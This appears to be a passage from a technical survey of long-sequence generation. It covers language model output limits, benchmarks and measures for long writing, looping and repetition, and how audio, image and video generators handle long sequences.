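For years, models accepted far more text than they could generate. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted two million tokens of input but could generate only 8,192. Its successor, described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), could generate 64,000, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) still listed that limit in August 2026.

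Google dropped the separate limit with Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list one limit of 1,048,576 tokens for the model's input and output together. Reasoning counts as output, so a 50,000-token prompt and 200,000 tokens of reasoning would leave about 800,000 tokens for the text.

Google Cloud specifies that Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, returns output in segments of at most 65,536 tokens, and that a program can extend the output by asking for a continuation. Sixteen full segments would fill the window. Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* gives the same figures for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and *Gemini context window token limits 2026* (2026), a guide by the software vendor AI Toolbox, gives them for Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Because the input and all the segments share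 one window, earlier segments presumably stay in the context while the model writes later ones. If so, the result is a single autoregressive sequence whose maximum length is exactly the length of Child and colleagues' longest sequence.

Anthropic and OpenAI still limit output to 128,000 tokens, separately from the context window. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists this limit for Claude Fable 5.2 and the current Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a context window more than twice as large as GPT-5.2's, but it can produce no more than the 128,000 tokens reported for GPT-5.2 in eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

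| Model | Context window | Output limit | Limit as share of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 8,192 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 64,000 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200,000 | 32,000 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 128,000 | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | 128,000 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 minus input | up to 100% |

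Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60–80 English words. At that rate, 128,000 tokens is 77,000 to 102,000 words, the length of a full novel. Argon's limit is 630,000 to 840,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*.

### Why output lagged behind input

LongWriter showed that one reason models write short outputs is that their fine-tuning examples mostly have short answers, since people rarely answer a request with 50,000 words. Adding long examples was enough to raise the limit on output length, so the architecture did not cause it.

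Another reason is that long responses take a lot of time and memory. At 100 tokens a second, a million-token response would take nearly three hours, and its cache would occupy memory that could serve other users. Software also tends to request short answers. According to Qwen's *Adaptive output token escalation design*, the company's coding tool caps responses at about 8,000 tokens by default and raises the cap only when an answer needs more tokens.

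Long prose is also hard to grade. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of many sample outputs. A program can quickly check the answer to a mathematics problem, and automatic tests can score a long program, but judging chapter 50 of a 100,000-word story requires a reader who remembers chapter 2. This makes it much harder to train models to write long prose than long programs.

### How much models actually write

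A higher output limit doesn't make a model write more. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3 output limited to ~4k tokens instead of 65k*, a developer complained that Gemini 3 Flash kept ending its documents at around 3,000 tokens, although its limit was 65,536 tokens. This is one user's experience, but it fits Wan and Chen's finding that models often miss a target of 10,000 words.

In Tanaka-Ishii's study of repeated phrases, newer models wrote more when asked for a very long story. She asked four OpenAI models for more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. The stories averaged 35,000 characters with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 111,000 with GPT-4o mini, 347,000 with GPT-5 mini and 601,000 with GPT-5. At about four characters per token, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 4 percent of the requested length and GPT-5 wrote 75 percent.

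That is a large improvement, but GPT-5's 20 parts averaged only about 7,500 tokens each, so the study doesn't show what a single response near the output limit would look like.

Models have done better with code, as Claude Opus 5's results on ProgramBench showed. The Chinese news report *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026) credits Gemini 4 Argon with helping Google's Chrome team restructure tens of millions of lines of code in weeks instead of months. But an agent produces such work through many separate edits and can test the code as it goes, so a codebase can grow longer than any context window without the model ever generating a long sequence.

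### The early benchmarks

In 2024, the main question was whether models could reach the requested length at all. LongWriter's benchmark has 120 writing requests and scores length and quality separately. If a user asks for l words and gets l′, the length score is

$$S = 100\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{l/l'-1}{2}\right) \;\text{ if } l' \le l, \qquad S = 100\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{l'/l-1}{3}\right) \;\text{ if } l' > l$$

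An article of half the requested length scores 50, and one of a third or less scores zero. GPT-4o graded the quality of the outputs, including their coherence, and could easily read each one in full.

HelloBench, from the same year, has 647 tasks such as answering open questions, summarizing and continuing a text. Most of the models tested on it could not write more than about 4,000 words, whether or not the request specified a length. Some wrote more, but often with severe repetition and declining quality.

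LongGenBench, also from 2024, tests whether a model completes a stated plan. For example, the model might have to describe a 100-floor tower floor by floor, with a gym on floor 34, offices on floors 10 to 20 and a garden on every tenth floor. It has to retain the instructions and track which floor it has reached, in outputs of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. All ten models tested had difficulty, including those with high scores on RULER, and they did worse at 32,000 tokens. However, a high score on LongGenBench doesn't require much coherence between floors, because a model could describe each one from the instructions and the floor number alone.

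LongProc, published by Princeton researchers in 2025, uses tasks with an exact procedure, such as converting a web page into a table or writing out every step of a search, so a program can check the whole output. All the models tested had context windows above 32,000 tokens, but open models typically failed at outputs of 2,000 tokens, and GPT-4o did much worse at 8,000 tokens than at shorter lengths. An early mistake can make a late step wrong, so these tasks test dependence between distant parts of the output better than the tower does. However, their outputs are less than a hundredth of the length Argon allows, and all these scores come from models that are now well behind the best.

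### Loops

A long input can make a model loop even when the correct answer is short. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced RIKER, a test that fills a database with invented facts and then generates leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it. The database supplies the correct answer to every question. An aggregation question might ask how many leases a landlord has, which takes a single number to answer. The models' output limits ranged from 25,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, and Roig treated responses that reached the limit as a sign of looping.

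The table gives the percentage of aggregation questions on which this happened, for documents totalling 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.3 | 11.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

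Larger models generally looped less, but high accuracy did not prevent looping. Qwen3-Next-80B had the best overall score at 200,000 tokens but still hit the limit on one in eight aggregation questions. Questions about a single document rarely caused the problem at any length.

Some of these responses may not have been loops. A model that wrote 50 tokens about each of the 637 documents in the largest collection would need about 32,000 tokens, which is more than the lowest limit. However, when Roig raised the sampling temperature for GLM-4.6 from 0.4 to 1.0, the number of cut-off responses fell from 184 to 4, out of about 4,200. A higher temperature should prevent loops, but it probably would not have stopped the model from going through the documents one by one.

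Sampling at a temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model is in a loop and gives 80 percent probability to the token that continues it and 20 percent to one that ends it. At a temperature of 1, the chance of staying in the loop for another 20 tokens is about 1 percent. At 0.4, the probability of continuing rises to 97 percent at each token, and the chance of staying for another 20 tokens rises to 54 percent. In practice, each repetition also tends to make the next one more likely.

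The added randomness at the higher temperature got GLM-4.6 out of its loops, but its accuracy fell from 37 to 27 percent.

### Repeated phrases across a whole book

People repeat themselves too, in a different way from a looping model. A novelist returns to names, places and turns of phrase introduced hundreds of pages earlier. Tanaka-Ishii measures this by counting repeated strings of characters. A text of n characters contains n − m + 1 strings of length m. If K of them are different, the number of repetitions is

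$$D_m = (n-m+1) - K_m$$

The word "banana" has five strings of length 2: ba, an, na, an and na. Only three are distinct, so there are two repetitions. In *The Hermit of Far End*, a novel of about 587,000 characters, some strings of nearly 60 characters occur more than once. Shuffling the text makes repetitions rare at much shorter lengths.

From these counts she estimates S, the effective number of different strings of each length that the text draws on, and fits the formula

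$$\log_2 S_m \propto (\log_2 m)^{\gamma}$$

A higher γ means the text keeps adding new strings as it gets longer, and a lower γ means it reuses old strings more. For each model, the study compared 100 stories with 100 human texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books.

| Model | γ, model's stories | γ, human texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.77 | 0.80 |
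| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 1.04 | 0.88 |

The oldest model reused slightly more text than human writers did, and the newest models reuse clearly less. Progress on loops has therefore taken the models past the human level of reuse. Tanaka-Ishii suggests that the models rely more on locally generated material, possibly because of next-token training and limited use of the context.

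The difference between the groups is not enough to tell whether a person or a model wrote a single story, because γ varies a lot among human books, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If their values follow a normal distribution, about one human book in eight has a γ at least as high as GPT-5's average. The prompt may also have contributed to the difference, since a request for 20 parts encourages new material in each. On an older measure, based only on the longest repeated string, GPT-5 is close to the human average.

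A lower γ wouldn't necessarily make the stories more coherent. The formula depends on how often strings occur, not where they occur, so reversing the order of the chapters would hardly change the result.

### Detecting the wrong order

Measures based on single words are even less sensitive to order, because shuffling a passage's sentences doesn't change its word counts or any score computed from them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose CHORD, a measure that does respond to order, in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*. They insert each passage into a prompt that asks a language model to sum up the coherence and ordering of the passage's ideas in one word. They then record the model's internal state at the last token, without letting it answer. This state is a long list of numbers that represents the passage as a point in space.

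They then compare the points for generated passages, g, with those for human ones, r. A function k is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. With bars for averages over pairs, the distance between the two groups is

$$s = \overline{k(g,g')} + \overline{k(r,r')} - 2\,\overline{k(g,r)}$$

If the groups overlap completely, the terms cancel. To scale the result, Liu and colleagues also measure the distances between pairs of human samples. They subtract the mean of those distances from the result and divide by their standard deviation, so a score of 6 is six standard deviations above the mean distance between human samples.

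The measure was tested on 500 human-written passages that had been damaged in various ways, with paraphrases of the same passages as a control. A useful measure should change much more when a passage is damaged than when it is paraphrased.

| Change | Perplexity | Word-count entropy | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 | −0.1 | 25.6 |
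| Contradictions added | 1.1 | 0.6 | 84.3 |
| Topic drifts | 1.8 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| Sentences shuffled | 7.4 | 0.0 | 358 |

Perplexity, computed here with GPT-2, detects the shuffling but changes less in response to contradictions than to a harmless paraphrase. CHORD distinguishes all of these types of damage from the paraphrase, although the scores in the table are for the most heavily damaged versions.

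The passages were only 100 to 400 words long. To apply CHORD to novels, researchers would need a large sample of generated novels and a model whose state at the last token reflects contradictions between chapters. Such a model may be hard to find, since some of the smaller models tested responded only weakly to reversed causes and drifting topics even within a few hundred words.

### Who can judge a book

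Most benchmarks for long writing use a language model as the judge, which is circular for very long texts. Language models' retrieval and reasoning scores drop between 128,000 and a million tokens, and this affects judges as much as writers. A judge that can't connect chapter 2 with chapter 50 won't lower a book's score for a contradiction between them.

Splitting the book into sections keeps the judge's inputs short but prevents it from comparing most of the book's statements with each other. Suppose a novel makes 10,000 factual statements. They form about 50 million pairs, any of which might conflict. A judge that reads 20 equal sections separately can compare only about 5 percent of these pairs, and the statements in them are close together, where the writing model was least likely to make a mistake. Summaries of earlier sections help with the main plot, but they will probably omit details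 such as the colour of a minor character's eyes.

Language models have done poorly in tests as judges of fiction, though the published results are for older models. NoCha, from 2024, used pairs of claims about recent novels, one true and one false. GPT-4o labelled both claims correctly in 56 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for guessing. FlawedFictions, from 2025, inserted plot holes into human stories and asked models to find them. Accuracy fell as the stories got longer, even though they were far shorter than novels. It also found that model-written stories triggered more than twice as many plot-hole detections as the human originals, but that ratio is only a rough indication because the detectors were unreliable.

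LongStoryEval, also from 2025, compared ways of judging whole books, using 600 newly published ones that averaged 121,000 tokens. Judging sections and combining the scores, or judging a summary, matched readers' ratings better than updating one verdict while reading through the book. But published books have mostly been edited, so plot coherence is rarely what separates popular ones from unpopular ones.

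Human readers remain the best judges, but their time is expensive. At 250 words a minute, reading a text as long as Argon's limit would take 42 to 56 hours. At $20 an hour, one reader would cost about $840 to $1,120. AI Toolbox puts Argon's price at $20 per million output tokens, so reading the text would cost 40 to 50 times as much as generating it. A fair test also needs several readers and many texts. FABLES, a 2024 study, spent $5,200 on checking summaries of 26 books, even though it kept costs down by hiring people who had already read the books. A test of newly generated novels can't save money this way because nobody has read them yet.

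There is no agreed test for outputs of a million tokens. The longest texts in the studies above, GPT-5's stories, are about a seventh of that length, and GPT-5 wrote them in 20 parts. A workable test could start with a database of facts, as RIKER does. The model would write a book consistent with a few thousand of them. Other models would then extract facts from the book, one short passage at a time, and a program would compare them with the database. Planting contradictions in some of the books would show how many the procedure misses. This test could measure consistency, and completion of a plan if the database includes one, but not whether the story develops.

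## Audio, images and video as long sequences

The choice of step changes the length of a sequence even more for sound and pictures than for text. Three minutes of music at the CD rate of 44,100 samples a second is 7.9 million steps for one channel. MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023, describes each second of music with 50 frames of four codes, so the same three minutes takes 36,000 steps, counting each code as one step. Child and colleagues' longest sequence, about a million steps, held 87 seconds of music as raw samples, but a sequence of that length would hold 87 minutes at MusicGen's rate.

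### What a codec discards

The codes come from a codec, which has an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder is a network that turns each short stretch of sound into a vector. The codebook is a table of vectors (2,048 in MusicGen). The codec finds the entry nearest to the encoder's vector and keeps only its row number, which is the code. The decoder, another network, rebuilds the sound from the codes.

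Training reduces the difference between the original and reconstructed sound, and pulls each encoder vector and its nearest codebook entry closer together. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so the decoder's gradient skips that step and passes to the encoder.

Many codecs use several codebooks, each encoding the error left by the one before. Suppose the encoder outputs the single number 7.3, and the first codebook contains 0, 4 and 8. The nearest entry is 8, which leaves an error of −0.7. If the second codebook contains −1, 0 and 1, the nearest entry is −1. The decoder receives 8 − 1 = 7, and a third codebook could correct most of the remaining 0.3.

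*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) calculates that MusicGen's four codes per frame come to 2,200 bits a second. At the 16 bits per sample used on CDs, the 32,000 samples in each second of audio would take 512,000 bits, so the codes use less than half a percent as many bits.

The detail a codec loses depends on how its training measures error. Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020) found in *Jukebox* that a codec trained only to match the waveform reproduced the low frequencies and lost the high ones. At their strongest compression, little above 2,000 hertz survived, which made the music sound muddy. They added a penalty for errors in the strength of each frequency, which recovered some of the missing sound but introduced a scratchy noise.

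The codec that reproduces recordings best isn't necessarily the best one for generating music. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared codecs with one and several codebooks at 25 frames a second. Those with several codebooks preserved more of the original recordings, but when a language model generated the codes, in-house music experts found the results less musical than those from a single codebook. Feng and colleagues attribute this to errors that carry over from one codebook to the next.

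They then doubled the frame rate of the single-codebook version to 50, which made the sequence twice as long. The sound was no cleaner, but the music improved. They attribute the improvement to each song supplying twice as many training targets. The shortest sequence is therefore not always the easiest to model well.

### Raw bytes in patches

An alternative is to keep the raw data and shorten the sequence inside the network. *MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023) cuts a sequence of bytes into patches of fixed size. A large transformer attends over the patches, with one vector for each. It passes its output to a small transformer, which predicts the bytes of the next patch one at a time. The small model has to work byte by byte because the bytes in a patch depend on each other. If the next patch is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog", predicting its three letters independently would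 also produce "cag" and "dot".

For T bytes in patches of P, the number of query-key pairs is of order

$$\frac{T^2}{P^2} + TP$$

The first term is for the large model and the second is for the small one. A 640 by 640 pixel colour image has 1,228,800 bytes, or 6,400 patches of 192 bytes each. Attention then needs about 5,500 times fewer pairs than it would over individual bytes.

Only the test at that image size justifies the "million-byte" in the paper's title. The audio sequences were 524,288 bytes long, or 16 seconds, and the text sequences were 8,192 bytes, although the books in one collection averaged 411,404 bytes. Yu and colleagues scored the large images only in bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts an image, not whether it can generate a coherent one.

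The benefit of the extra length was small. MEGABYTE scored 2.282 bits per byte on the 640-pixel images, while Perceiver AR, an earlier design that handled 12,000 bytes at a time, scored 2.345 with the same computing budget. That is an improvement of less than 3 percent with a hundred times as much context, and some of it may be due to other differences between the designs.

Yu and colleagues also removed the large model, which carries information between distant patches. The loss rose by less than 1 percent on 256×256-pixel images and by 5 percent on audio, but it doubled on scientific papers. The overall layout of a picture may take few bits to specify, in which case the change in average loss understates its importance. Still, distant context improved prediction least on images, which had the longest sequences.

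*Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) trained a three-level model on even longer sequences, of 5 million bytes, using a single processor with 80 GB of memory. The model scored 2.448 bits per byte on a collection of old books, while MEGABYTE, with about three times as many parameters, had scored 1.000 using windows of 8,192 bytes. As in the Sparse Transformer's piano table, the longest context coincided with much worse prediction. The top level, which connects distant parts of the text, was a Mamba model, so self-attention did not carry the long-range information. Single-level models did better whenever the sequence fitted in memory.

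Other byte-level hierarchies are mainly meant to replace word pieces in ordinary language models. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) splits text at spaces instead of every eight bytes, and its one-billion-parameter model beat MEGABYTE on all but one evaluation. In *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026), a small network learns where each segment should end.

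### From samples to songs

DeepMind's WaveNet (2016) generated sound one sample at a time, which limited it to a few seconds of musical context. Two of the Sparse Transformer's four authors also worked on Jukebox, which OpenAI published a year later. Jukebox kept the sparse attention but applied it to compressed codes instead of individual audio samples.

Three transformers generate Jukebox's codes at three levels of detail. Each code at the coarsest level covers 128 samples, and the model at that level can attend to 8,192 codes, so its window spans 1,048,576 samples. The longest sequence in the 2019 paper was the same length, but compression let OpenAI use a network of five billion parameters instead of three million.

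At the CD rate, that window lasts only 24 seconds. To generate a longer song, the model moves the window forward and continues from what remains in it. Dhariwal and colleagues heard coherent music throughout the window and similar harmonies beyond it, but wrote that "we would never hear choruses or melodies that repeat". The songs still had plausible openings and endings, because the model's input always included the fraction of the song that had elapsed. Dhariwal and colleagues judged the songs by listening to them themselves, without a panel.

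Jukebox generates a three-minute song in 1.3 million steps, one for each code across its three levels, but no step can attend to more than 8,192 codes at its own level.

Google researchers introduced AudioLM in 2022. One of its models generates semantic tokens, which carry the words or notes, and others add acoustic tokens, which carry the voice or instrument. In a test on short speech clips, listeners correctly distinguished its continuations from real recordings 51.2 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. MusicLM applied the same division to music in 2023 and generated five-minute pieces.

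MusicGen replaced this chain of models with a single transformer. It predicts four codes at each step, staggered so that each code for a frame comes one step after the previous one. Thirty seconds of music contains 6,000 codes but takes only 1,503 steps. The model was trained on 30-second windows, so a longer piece again requires a sliding window.

Current models have lower code rates, and some can keep a whole song in context. StepAudio 3 Music, from the Chinese company StepFun, generates songs of up to five and a half minutes. At 50 codes a second, the longest song takes 16,500 steps, about half of the model's 32,768-token context, so the model can attend directly to the first chorus while generating the last. *Muse* (2026) also keeps a song's earlier sections in one sequence, with a text description of the style before each new section. *InspireMusic* (2025) uses 75 codes a second, and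 Modrzejewski and colleagues report 25 for Alibaba's Qwen-Music.

| Representation | Steps per second | Three minutes of music |
|---|---|---|
| Raw samples, one channel | 44,100 | 7,938,000 |
| Jukebox, finest level | 5,513 | 992,250 |
| Jukebox, coarsest level | 345 | 62,016 |
| MusicGen | 200 | 36,000 |
| InspireMusic | 75 | 13,500 |
| StepAudio 3 Music | 50 | 9,000 |
| Qwen-Music | 25 | 4,500 |

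A song can take more steps as musical notation than as these codes. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) describes a dataset in which one of the longer songs has about 10,900 notes. At three tokens per note, its score takes about 32,700 tokens, nearly twice as many as the codes for StepAudio's longest song. Because scores can be this long, many models that generate notation train only on short segments.

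StepAudio's codes specify only part of the sound. A diffusion model turns them into audio in 30-second chunks, starting each chunk as random noise and refining the whole chunk over several rounds. It receives the codes for the current chunk and the last two seconds of the previous one. If the codes leave out some quality of the singer's voice, the system has no other way to preserve it from the first chorus to the last. The autoregressive part of the system therefore tests long-range musical structure, but not consistency of sound.

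StepAudio 3 Music ranked fourth among the systems with vocals in blind votes on Artificial Analysis's Music Arena. SongBench, a model that predicts ratings from 1 to 10, gave StepAudio 3 Music's songs 6.55 for structure, compared with 6.88 for Mureka V9 and 6.51 for Suno V5.5, two commercial systems. The score rose to 6.59 when StepAudio 3 Music first wrote out the chords and melody as a plan, and to 6.64 when another language model edited the plan. These gains are small, and Feng and colleagues had also used SongBench to select training data.

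Neither the votes nor the scores measure whether a chorus returns with the same melody. The melody probably does return in many current songs, since the model can attend to the earlier chorus and the training data label each section. But the model can also see from the lyrics where the words repeat, which makes the task easier than composing a long instrumental piece. Feng and colleagues still list "very long temporal dependencies" among the areas that need improvement.

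Speech can be compressed even more. VibeVoice, which Microsoft released in 2025, uses 7.5 frames a second and can generate 90 minutes of conversation, or about 40,500 frames. It produces each frame with a small diffusion model. The user supplies the script, so a coherent 90-minute conversation is evidence that the voices stay stable, but little evidence that the model can plan a conversation.

A model can also generate music by refining the whole track together instead of producing it in order. Stable Audio 2, a diffusion model, makes tracks of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds this way. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that the one controlled comparison of autoregressive models with a close relative of diffusion found that neither was better overall.

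### Images from coarse to fine

OpenAI's Image GPT (2020) generated pictures pixel by pixel. It reduced each pixel to one of 512 colours, so each pixel took one step instead of three. Its images were at most 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 steps. Image codecs soon made larger pictures practical. With one code for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, a 256 by 256 image becomes 256 codes instead of 196,608 bytes.

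Early code-based models such as VQGAN generated these codes row by row, like text. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VAR, which starts with a single code for the whole image, then generates successively finer grids of codes until it reaches the full 16 by 16 grid. It generates all the codes in a grid at once, using all the coarser grids as context.

The table gives their results on 256-pixel images from ImageNet. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

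| Model | Parameters | Sequential steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN, row by row | 227 million | 256 | 18.65 |
| ViT-VQGAN, row by row | 1.7 billion | 1,024 | 4.17 |
| DiT-XL/2, diffusion | 675 million | 250 | 2.27 |
| VAR | 310 million | 10 | 3.30 |
| VAR | 2 billion | 10 | 1.92 |

Discarding weak samples lowered the largest VAR model's FID to 1.73. Real photographs held out from training score 1.78, so FID can hardly measure further improvement on this test.

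Most of VAR's advantage over VQGAN seems to come from the new order. When Tian and colleagues switched a row-by-row model to coarse-to-fine generation and kept the other settings the same, its FID fell from 18.65 to 5.22 and generation took about an 80th of the time. The sequence was longer, since their training totals imply about 680 codes per image with the coarser grids included, compared with 256 for the final grid alone. Generation was still faster because fewer steps had to run one after another.

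A coarse grid also sets a common layout for distant parts of the picture. In a row-by-row model, the first codes of a face fix its position and lighting, and the model has to stay consistent with them for hundreds of steps. VAR generates the rough layout in its first few grids and adds detail in later ones. *MVAR* (2025) finds that each grid depends mainly on the one just before it, so most of the attention to earlier grids is redundant.

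*Autoregressive Models in Vision* (2024) warns that higher resolution makes the sequences even longer. *Learning to Expand Images for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025) adds that VAR must keep all its grids in memory while it generates. But an image would need to be 16,384 pixels square for its final grid to hold a million codes. OpenAI described the image generator it added to GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive but did not disclose how many codes it uses per image.

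### Drift in video

Video generators that work sequentially usually produce a chunk of several frames, add it to the earlier frames and continue. Most use diffusion within each chunk, so they are autoregressive only from one chunk to the next. Their results can show whether a model can build on a long past, but not whether it can do so while sampling one code at a time.

Their output tends to drift. According to *ABot-World-0* (2026), the picture may lose quality, people may change identity, and motion may slow or stop. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) distinguishes two causes. In error accumulation, flaws build up in the picture, such as increasingly saturated colours. In attribute drift, the model forgets earlier content, so a character's coat might change colour. Longer context should help mainly with attribute drift, because a model with every earlier frame in its context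 could still copy the flaws in those frames.

Exposure bias is one source of error accumulation. Self Forcing, a 2025 method, reduces it by training the model on its own output, according to *AlayaWorld* (2026). The model generates a short video chunk by chunk, and a teacher network trained on real videos evaluates the result. Training adjusts the model to bring its videos closer to the teacher's.

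The remedy covers only the lengths used in training. *LongForcing* (2026) notes that Self Forcing trains within a short window, and *StableWorld* (2026) shows how it fails beyond that. If the video stayed in one place, small differences between frames accumulated until the picture was severely damaged, but this rarely happened when the scene changed often. A new scene probably helps because the model no longer has to copy details from a flawed earlier frame.

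Some successors therefore change the teacher's input. In earlier methods, the teacher scores a new chunk together with the damaged frames before it, which can bias the score. *Rollout-Marginal Distillation for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) removes those frames from the teacher's input. A model trained on five-second videos kept better picture quality than earlier methods over about 60 seconds, and one example runs for 500 seconds.

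These results suggest that the model can keep errors from building up over 500 seconds of video, but they don't show that it can use 500 seconds of context, because it attends only to a sliding window of recent frames. If the camera leaves a room and returns after the frames showing it have dropped out of the window, the model has to generate the room from scratch.

In 2025, researchers at Nvidia, Stanford and other institutions extended a diffusion model from a few seconds of video to a full minute, which took more than 300,000 tokens, and trained it on *Tom and Jerry* cartoons. Attention operated only within three-second segments, and test-time training layers, which store context in their weights, linked the segments. Human judges preferred the resulting stories to those from other recurrent designs, though the videos still had visible flaws. The model also refined the whole minute together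 instead of generating it in order, so the experiment is evidence for recurrent memory but hardly bears on autoregressive self-attention.

### Worlds that last a minute or two

A world model generates video in response to a user's actions, so it can't generate the whole sequence in advance. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) describes how Genie 3 makes each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action. Interactive video is a good test of memory because the user can turn around at any time and check whether a house is still there.

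Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Genie 2 kept a world consistent for up to a minute and could redraw places that had gone out of view. Genie 3 stayed consistent for minutes at 24 frames a second, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Google DeepMind's page for the October 2026 model, *Genie 4*, lists "around a minute" of continuous interaction. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) cites The Verge as reporting that Genie 4 keeps a scene coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as the public version of Genie 3.

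Advertised durations have grown little in two years, while the pictures have become more realistic and gained sound. The cost of running the model for each user may partly explain the limit. Google DeepMind also warns that visual details and object permanence drift as a simulation runs longer, so a longer session would probably have more visible errors.

Genie 4 is also only a partial test of autoregressive generation. 虎嗅网 reports that its developers describe it as combining a language model with a diffusion model. Gemini 3.8 Flash plans events during the simulation, so that a kitchen fire leads to smoke and then sprinklers. Part of the coherence over time may therefore come from text plans rather than attention to earlier frames.

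### Whether compression has removed the need

The claim that compression has made million-step attention unnecessary holds up well for music and single images. A five-minute song is about 15,000 steps at StepAudio's rate, and an hour-long album would be 180,000. Language models routinely accept longer sequences. A longer window is unlikely to fix the remaining flaws in generated songs, because the whole song already fits.

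Video sequences are long even when each frame is compressed. An image codec that spends 256 codes on each small frame produces 6,144 codes a second at 24 frames a second, or a million in less than three minutes. At Genie 3's resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with one code per 16-by-16 block, a million codes last 12 seconds. Video codecs shorten these sequences a lot by also compressing across time. But even at the 300,000 tokens a minute used in the one-minute experiment, a million tokens last about three and a half minutes, and a two-hour film would take 36 million.

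To fit that film into a million steps, a codec could use only about six codes per frame. Alternatively, the autoregressive model might generate one frame a second and leave the rest to a diffusion model, much as StepAudio's language model leaves the fine detail of the sound to one. Two hours would then take 1.8 million codes at 256 per frame. Most of those frames show people and places that have appeared before, so a better codec or a selective memory could probably shorten the sequence further.

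Interactive video has less room for such savings, because the model must show every frame as soon as the user acts. *ABot-World-0*, which describes a system for a single desktop processor, calls dense attention over the full history infeasible. Larger machines would help, but at 24 frames a second, a model has only 42 milliseconds per frame. By the earlier calculation, eight H100s would take 18 milliseconds to read the weights of Llama 3 70B and a million-token cache once. A diffusion model of that size with a similar cache would be too slow if it needed three passes per frame.
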